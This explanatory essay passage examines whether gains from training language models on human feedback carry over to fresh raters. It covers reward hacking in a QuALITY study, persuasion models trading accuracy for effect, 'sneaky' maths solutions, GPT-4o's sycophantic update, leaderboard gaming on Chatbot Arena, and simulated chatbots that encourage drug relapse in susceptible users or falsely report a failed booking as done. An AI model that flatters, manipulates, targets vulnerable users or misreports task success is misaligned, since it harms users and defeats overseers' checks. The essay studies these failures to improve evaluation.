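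They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage in the general reward set-up, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because it can read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and improved the reward model's instructions. After these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward, and the hacking disappeared.

In a further test, the critics again removed the passages from the reward model and shortened them for the policy, but kept the new model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but the original decline must also have depended on the older model or its instructions. The critics count only a fall in accuracy as reward hacking here, but a rise in reward while accuracy stays flat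 is still exploitation of feedback in the sense used so far.

The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, but they didn't retrain the programming model. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward, which has the same flaw, or repeat the human study. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the team had an academic budget.

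The original authors replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. A real evaluator with little time can't check a long document, so they gave the reward model no document. They said shortening inputs is common in training software, and that they had never instructed or rewarded the model to deceive people. They also cited earlier debate studies in which the judges couldn't read the passage, but the critics point out that those judges had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

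The critics also complain that the paper never mentions these choices, which is slightly unfair because an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so most readers would have taken the omission for shorthand.

Feedback does often come from people who can't check everything, but asking the policy about a passage it can't read is much harder to defend, since no developer would do this on purpose. The rises in approval of 9.4 and 6.0 points are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary training on human feedback does.

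The human results are less affected, because the evaluators did have the whole passage. They approved far more of the trained model's wrong answers than the original model's, and that is true however the model learned to write them. So outputs optimized against other people's judgments can mislead fresh people. It is unsettled how often ordinary training produces such outputs. The programming result has fewer known problems, but it depends on ten evaluators, and the statistical test of whether individuals got worse barely reached the usual threshold (p = 0.049).

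### Influence learned from some people and tried on others

Other researchers have deliberately tried to influence people. Their experiments can't show how often misleading behavior arises by accident, but they show how well a weakness found in one group carries over to another.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a game in which people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and sometimes won a cent. Before each choice, a program decided which squares would pay. Over the whole game it had to assign exactly 25 payments to each square, so neither was better, but its goal was to make people prefer one of them.

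The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people who had already played. They then trained the program, which they call an adversary, against this imitation. The adversary learned to assign rewards to the target square early on. Once a player had settled on that square, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to rounds in which the player probably wouldn't choose it.

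Finally, 157 new people played against the adversary. They chose the target 70% of the time, whereas the imitation had chosen it 76.4% of the time. Relative to an even split of 50%, the adversary gained 20 points with the new people and 26.4 with the imitation, a transfer ratio of 0.76. The imitation is the counterpart of a reward model here, so the shortfall may come from its errors as well as from differences between the two groups of people.

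Dezfouli and colleagues also tested the adversary on a simple learning algorithm, which chose the target only 55.2% of the time. New people largely shared the weakness of the first 484 people, but a researcher who had used the algorithm as the held-out judge would have calculated a transfer ratio of 0.2 and might have concluded that the weakness was peculiar to those 484.

The method also worked in two other games. In a test of attention, people had to press a key for a common shape but not for a rare one. Reordering the shapes raised new players' errors from 9.5 to 11.7. In an investment game, the adversary repaid people generously at first to gain their trust, then kept most of their money. It earned slightly less from new people than from the imitation.

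Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, needed far fewer people. Participants judged things such as whether someone earns over $50,000 a year or whether a text is toxic, with help from an AI prediction and an explanation of which details mattered. For each of four tasks, the researchers modeled how 42 to 80 people responded to explanations. They then adjusted the explanations to push decisions in a chosen direction, without changing the predictions.

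When explanations were optimized to bias people against a particular group, such as women in the income task, newly recruited participants made significantly less fair decisions than people who saw standard explanations. They generally didn't notice anything odd. When the aim was to help, the same technique made people's decisions more accurate in most tasks. Fresh people responded to the optimized explanations in both cases, so a developer couldn't tell from their response alone whether the explanations were meant to bias or to help.

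In the largest experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 adults in the UK talked with AI models that tried to change their political opinions. The team used about 56,000 conversations from its first study to train a reward model to predict changes of opinion. In the second study, a language model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Both studies recruited through the platform Prolific, so a few people may have taken part in both, but most of the second group must have been new.

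With open-weight models, choosing replies in this way moved opinions by a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. For a small Llama model, the total effect on opinion rose from about 6 points to about 9, as much as a standard version of GPT-4o achieved. The optimization was light, since choosing the best of 12 gives a KL divergence of about 1.6 per reply, or about 11 over a typical seven-turn conversation. With models that had already been through a commercial developer's training, the average extra effect was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts differed less from one another.

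Participants responded to the number of factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of opinion change. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded them, because when the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A likely explanation is that models make more mistakes when they pack in more facts, and that the mistakes do little to make the facts less persuasive. If so, optimization can lower accuracy even though nobody prefers a false statement to a true one.

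Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI hasn't published what changed between them, but as far as outsiders know, the training wasn't aimed at persuasion. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. This hints that a developer's ordinary training can also make a model more convincing and less accurate, though the researchers had instructed both models to persuade, which most users don't do.

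### Errors learned without any human ratings

Training a policy to fool another model can also teach it to fool people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, trained a larger model to solve grade-school maths problems and a smaller one to check the solutions. The larger model earned a reward for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The two models trained in alternating rounds, so the checker learned to spot the latest tricks and the sneaky solutions became more subtle.

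People with limited time then judged solutions from different training rounds. They were worse at spotting the wrong solutions from later rounds, although the training had used no human judgments. They were also better at recognizing the helpful model's correct solutions from later rounds.

The mistakes that fool a model therefore partly overlap with those that fool people, at least in maths. The policies described earlier that refused harmless requests and declared the refusal correct would hardly have fooled a person. But a rater pool can be completely separate from everything used in training and still make the errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

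### Confidence and flattery

Exploits carry over to new raters because people share weaknesses. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive (Hosking and colleagues, 2023), flattering (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) or long (Kabir and colleagues, 2023).

Sharma and colleagues studied comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that human raters were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's beliefs, and that training against a model of these preferences sometimes favored agreement with the user over truth.

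An assertive tone and flattery pose different problems for a held-out check. Every reader of an answer sees the same confident tone, so any pool of raters will probably show a liking for it. Flattery is aimed at a particular person. If a user believes that a certain diet cures migraines and the model agrees, the user may be pleased, but a held-out rater who later reads the conversation and has no opinion about the diet has less reason to be. If the held-out rater instead starts a new conversation, the model can agree with the new rater's beliefs, and the check will miss the flattery. To test for flattery, developers should therefore have at least some held-out raters judge other people's conversations.

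Later research suggests a way to strengthen this test. According to the same 2026 paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that models supported both sides of a moral conflict, depending on whose account they were given. Each side might be satisfied with its own answer, but a rater who sees both conversations can tell that the model contradicted itself, without needing to know who was right.

Expertise helps raters catch other forms of agreeableness. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. A doctor could spot the faulty premise at once, but the person who made the request presumably believed it, and another layperson might too.

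### More raters or better-equipped raters

A developer who worries about shared error could recruit more fresh raters or give the same number more time, training or tools. More raters may not be enough, because when most people are fooled, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose that nine of the three-minute readers from Wen and colleagues vote on each answer, that they err independently, and that all questions are equally hard. Before training with the task-specific reward, one reader is wrong 43% of the time and the majority of nine 33% of the time. After training, those rates are 58.5% and 70%.

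More time should help in this case. At a typical reading speed, a person can read about a fifth of a QuALITY passage in three minutes. The dataset's correct answers came from small groups of people with no time limit, so careful readers can evidently find them, but those people weren't shown a misleading argument. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' ability, so their experiment can't show how much of the effect would have remained if the evaluators had had longer to read.

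Careful judgments take longer, so a developer gets fewer of them. Suppose the true improvement is zero, but quick raters' approval rises by 9.4 points, as it did with the general reward. Quick raters take three minutes per judgment, while careful raters take thirty and are never fooled. Half of each budget goes to judging the model before training and half to judging it afterward. The table gives the typical error in the measured improvement from the false gain and random noise together, assuming judgments are independent.

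| Total rating time | Quick judgments | Typical error | Careful judgments | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 400 | 10.6 points | 40 | 15.8 points |
| 150 hours | 3,000 | 9.6 points | 300 | 5.8 points |
| 1,000 hours | 20,000 | 9.4 points | 2,000 | 2.2 points |

In this example, careful judgments become the better choice at about 50 hours. Below that, the noise in a few careful judgments causes more error than the quick raters' bias. The study by Wen and colleagues used 150 hours. If careful raters were still fooled half as much as quick ones, their typical error at 150 hours would be 7.4 points, which is lower than the quick raters' error.

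Expertise and tools aren't a guarantee either. The programming evaluators knew Python and could run the code, and nine out of ten still got worse. They mainly checked the code by writing a few simple tests, which is what the training reward imitated. A developer should therefore hold out methods of checking as well as people. A second group of programmers who also write two or three simple tests adds little, but one programmer with a large set of unusual inputs might find the errors.

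The evidence on AI assistance for raters is mixed. Kirchner and colleagues summarize earlier studies in which two people or models argue for opposite answers before a judge. In one, debate between people didn't make time-limited human judges more accurate. In another, human judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong side. In a third, models trained only to be persuasive helped non-expert judges. Most of these studies used QuALITY questions and let judges see only quotations from the passage, so they may be weak evidence about other kinds of error.

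Automatic detectors need testing on errors that training itself has produced. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. When it was tested on flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, it scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. On the models from Wen and colleagues' own experiment, it did little better than guessing.

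Another approach is to make the outputs easier to check. In the maths experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, a model trained only for correct answers became very accurate, but its solutions were hard for people to evaluate in limited time. Training it to convince the small checker as well kept its solutions readable but made it somewhat less accurate. Readable solutions could make every later rater more reliable, including the held-out ones.

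Sometimes a rater mainly needs to know what happened next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping chatbot on ratings from another language model playing the customer. Only the chatbot could see the products' full details. When the customer rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell, until customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions on offer had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, but none of them did.

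The researchers then let the simulated customer find out about the product before giving a rating. Satisfaction and real value now rose together. They report that people in an online study also got better results from the chatbot trained this way and were more satisfied with it. Adding more fresh customers at the checkout would probably not have exposed the false claim, since they would have been as pleased with it as the first one, but a customer who had switched the television on would have known it was false.

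Later feedback helps only if it brings new information. In the persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. About 40% of the change in their opinions remained, and many people still held views that the model had talked them into.

Quick and careful raters can also judge the same sample of outputs. The difference between the gains they report is then an estimate of how much of the quick raters' gain depends on not looking closely. The careful raters should also examine some outputs that the quick raters unanimously approved, because agreement can hide a shared error.

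## Evidence from deployed systems and public leaderboards

Companies that run chatbots collect judgments from far more people than an experiment can recruit. Sometimes two different groups judge the same model, which provides a natural test of whether one group's approval carries over to the other. These tests are hard to interpret because companies change several things at once and publish few numbers, but they involve real products and users.

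### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

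The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before the launch.

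| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | Some felt the model was "slightly" off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too quick to validate people and pushed too hard to keep the conversation going,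 but OpenAI released it anyway.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

The users whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings shaped the model were training raters, and the users in the A/B test were close to being held-out raters. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so the overlap between the groups was probably small. The users in the test approved of the model, as the check requires. OpenAI published no approval rates, so nobody outside the company can calculate a transfer ratio. The update also changed the model's memory and training data, so it's unclear from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

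### Why more users wouldn't have helped

Users' approval was itself misleading, and a larger A/B test would only have measured it more precisely. Each tester heard praise for their own ideas, so a second sample of ordinary users would most likely have approved too. A longer test might not have helped either, at least if OpenAI had judged it by return visits, because those had also gone up.

Passing the A/B test was therefore no evidence against flattery, since users probably approve of a flattering update at least as often as a sound one. The experts' unease was better evidence, but its strength depends on how often they object to sound updates. Suppose one update in ten is too flattering and the experts object to 80% of those. If they also object to 40% of sound updates, an objection raises the chance that an update is too flattering from 10% to only 18%. If they object to 10% of sound updates,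 it raises the chance to 47%. OpenAI hasn't published its testers' record, and one case in which they were right is little evidence of how reliable they are.

Complaints began right after the release. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Perhaps the public noticed what the A/B testers hadn't because people were now deliberately trying absurd ideas and showing the replies to others, who had no stake in the praise. But the complainers were vocal and self-selected, and most users may have continued to like the update.

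The withdrawal also exposed a weakness in comparing each version with the one before. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. If each update is slightly more flattering than the last and users slightly prefer it, every update passes its comparison while the flattery accumulates. A developer could catch this by having raters with no stake in the replies compare each new version with the same old one.

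### OpenAI's changes and a second disagreement

After the episode, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early.

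The volunteers are also users judging their own conversations, so they may well enjoy flattery as much as the A/B testers did, although they can explain their reactions. Letting experts block a launch seems more important, because in April OpenAI already had a second pool of raters who disagreed with its users but had no rule for handling the disagreement.

Users and experts disagreed again after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The new model validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Also in October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting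 with users, in a message linked to a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Both groups could be right, since the psychiatrists judged conversations about mental health and the users judged their everyday chats. But a company that looked only at its users' ratings would have seen GPT-5's new restraint mainly as a change for the worse.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, write their own prompts and vote between replies from two unnamed models. The platform turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use, on a scale like the one for chess ratings. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

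The site's many voters bring new prompts every day, which is useful in held-out raters. But companies can test models on the site before release and train on what they learn there, so the voters may not be fully held out.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million votes on 243 models. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested 10 over three months. The companies could withhold the weaker scores. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

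Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the winner's score, as in the earlier example with 20 checkpoints, but Arena and Singh and colleagues disagree about how much. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper reports it as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes.

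A rough calculation supports Arena on the part of the score inflation that comes from luck. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good models would be rated about 14 points too high on average. That corresponds to only about 2 percentage points in votes won.

In a real test, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, but the researchers' point was that a company could publish the luckier score. With margins of about 20 points, the higher of the two scores will be about 6 points too high on average.

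Arena is also right that new votes remove this kind of inflation, but they don't remove an advantage that comes from voters' tastes. In a second test, Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about twice its standard error, so voters probably preferred one of them. If they preferred it for its tone, new voters of the same kind would prefer it too. Arena replied that any sizable boost must come from real improvements in the model, but a large and lasting boost could equally come from a taste or an error that its voters share.

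### Training on Arena's data

Private testing also gives a company data. Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts Cohere could collect rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. They estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Once a company trains on Arena votes, Arena's voters become a training pool, even if next month's voters are new.

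To measure the effect of training on Arena data, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times with the same amount of training, changing only the share of examples from Arena. They tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, whose 500 prompts come from Arena, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU score |
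|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains don't carry over to tasks outside Arena. The MMLU results only weakly support this. The fall was small and didn't grow steadily with the amount of Arena data, and there is no reason to expect practice with chat prompts to improve scores on a multiple-choice test.

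Arena objected that no human voted in this experiment. GPT-4o judged the replies, so the result can't show that people on the leaderboard would have liked them more. The experiment also held out prompts but not raters, and learning to answer the kind of question people ask on Arena can be a real improvement. On Arena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A better test would have Arena voters and a separate group of raters with other prompts judge the three models, then compare the gains.

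### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a second-place score of 1,417 on the leaderboard. The software developer Willison pointed out in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released. The Decoder (2025) reported that by April 12 the released version was also on the leaderboard, in 32nd place.

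The platform called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta answered that it experiments with many versions and that it had optimized this one for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The model's name on the site did include the word "Experimental".

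The same population of voters judged both versions and preferred the experimental one, so the fall from 2nd to 32nd does not show a failure to transfer to new raters. The drop in rank also exaggerates the difference between the versions, since many models near each other on the leaderboard have almost the same score. Still, the case shows that a company can greatly change a model's standing by tuning it for these voters.

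More votes from Arena visitors wouldn't settle the separate question of whether the voters were wrong to prefer the experimental version. But the platform published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, so outsiders could read the replies and check their factual claims.

### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena has fixed the mismatch between tested and released models more thoroughly than the problem of private testing. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that wants an early public score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Companies may still test several variants in private, and Arena still shares conversation data with them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that, since September 2025, a model tested anonymously has carried a "preliminary"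 label until it has collected enough votes after its release. Waiting for these votes deals with lucky scores, but not with companies choosing a model to suit the voters.

In July 2026, Arena also added a factuality ranking, which users have to switch on. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes it as a weighted combination of votes and the correctness of a reply's claims. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores, so a high place in the main ranking is weak evidence of accuracy. This doesn't mean voters like false claims, because a model that refuses to answer makes no errors and wins few votes.

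That same month, Arena started publishing launch-day scores from a reward model trained on millions of its votes. It replaces these scores with results from human votes as they come in. Arena tested the method on models released after the reward model's training data ended, and the predicted rankings had a correlation above 0.98 with the rankings from human votes. However, nobody had trained those models against this reward model. If companies could query it freely and optimize for it, the correlation could fall, as it did between reward models and human raters in the experiments on summaries.

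Arena now also tracks what AI agents do while they carry out tasks with tools. Its Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, counts unauthorized actions, false attributions and false reports that a task is complete. Such measures depend less on whether the user was pleased, but they can also be flawed. Until September, Arena's score for how well agents respond to correction measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model therefore had more chances to earn credit if it made more mistakes, and earned none if it got things right the first time.

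### Behavior aimed at a few users

Leaderboards and A/B tests report averages, so they can miss behavior that affects very few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how such behavior can arise. They used language models to simulate users who talked to a chatbot and rated its replies. They trained the chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on the best- and worst-rated replies, collected new conversations with the trained version, and repeated the process.

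In one setting, users described a harmful urge, such as returning to drug use. Most gave the chatbot high ratings for sensible advice, but some gave it high ratings for encouraging the urge. A short background description hinted at which kind of user was speaking, such as by suggesting they were gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Further tests showed that it could target these users even when the description didn't mention gullibility.

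Suppose a developer checks this chatbot with a random panel of $n$ people, and a share $s$ of the population is susceptible. The chance that the panel includes no susceptible person is

$$(1-s)^n$$

With $s$ = 2% and a panel of 20, this is 0.67, so about two panels in three would contain nobody who could trigger the behavior. A panel needs 149 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one such person. The table gives these figures for other values of $s$.

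| Share of people susceptible | Chance that a panel of 20 includes none | Panel needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 0.15% | 97% | about 2,000 |
| 0.07% | 99% | about 4,300 |

The last two shares come from OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT conversations after GPT-5's release, as reported by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. About 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups show how small a share of users an at-risk group can be, although they aren't the same as the people who are susceptible to manipulation. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is still 560,000 people.

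Including a susceptible person isn't enough either, because that person likes the harmful reply and gives it a thumbs-up, which raises the chatbot's score. Even if all of the 2% of users who are susceptible switched from disapproval to approval, the overall approval rate would rise by only 2 points, less than the standard error of 400 independent comparisons. Susceptible users also have to raise the relevant subject. If they talk about a harmful urge in one conversation out of ten, the developer needs about 1,500 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

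Someone who isn't susceptible then has to read that conversation. An easier approach is to give the chatbot the same request several times, changing only the description of the user, and compare its replies. Williams and colleagues did this with two nearly identical users, and the chatbot gave one harmful encouragement and the other sound advice. The method works well when testers can guess which details affect the chatbot's replies, but guessing may be difficult with real users and long histories.

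Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did little to reveal the harmful behavior. The trained chatbots often scored about the same on them as before training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the benchmark scores, but the harmful behavior mostly remained.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but not always. In another setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed, and the chatbot had learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. With screening, it stopped lying and learned to talk people out of the trip instead. A judge that filters the training data is part of the training, so the chatbot can learn to get past it.

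The researchers simulated all the users and decided how the susceptible ones would respond, so the experiment can't show how many real users would reward harmful advice or how often commercial training would find them. It shows that training on feedback can find a small group of such users if one exists. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behavior when trained on simulated feedback.

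### Feedback from users and from paid raters

Paid raters are harder to target than users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal much more in conversation, and a chatbot with a memory may have still more information about them. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes worsened the flattery in its April update. Annotators who converse with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, are more like users in this respect.

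Users also have a stake in the answer, which makes them easier to flatter than a paid rater who reads the exchange later. But that stake can also improve their feedback, because someone who runs the code or follows the directions finds out whether they work. OpenAI still describes a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something went wrong. A thumbs-up for advice the user hasn't tried is much weaker evidence.

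Arena's voters fall between the two groups. They write their own prompts and may hope for a particular answer, but in an ordinary comparison the models have little information about them beyond what they type. A model tuned on Arena votes might therefore learn a style that pleases most visitors without learning to single out particular users. If a company then gives that model a memory and trains it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the company's users, a good Arena score is weak evidence of how the model will treat the most vulnerable of them.

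To run a held-out check on such a product, the developer could ask users for permission to show some of their conversations to paid raters. The raters should see what the tools did as well as what the chatbot wrote. In the booking example, they would learn from the tool's error message that there was no ticket.
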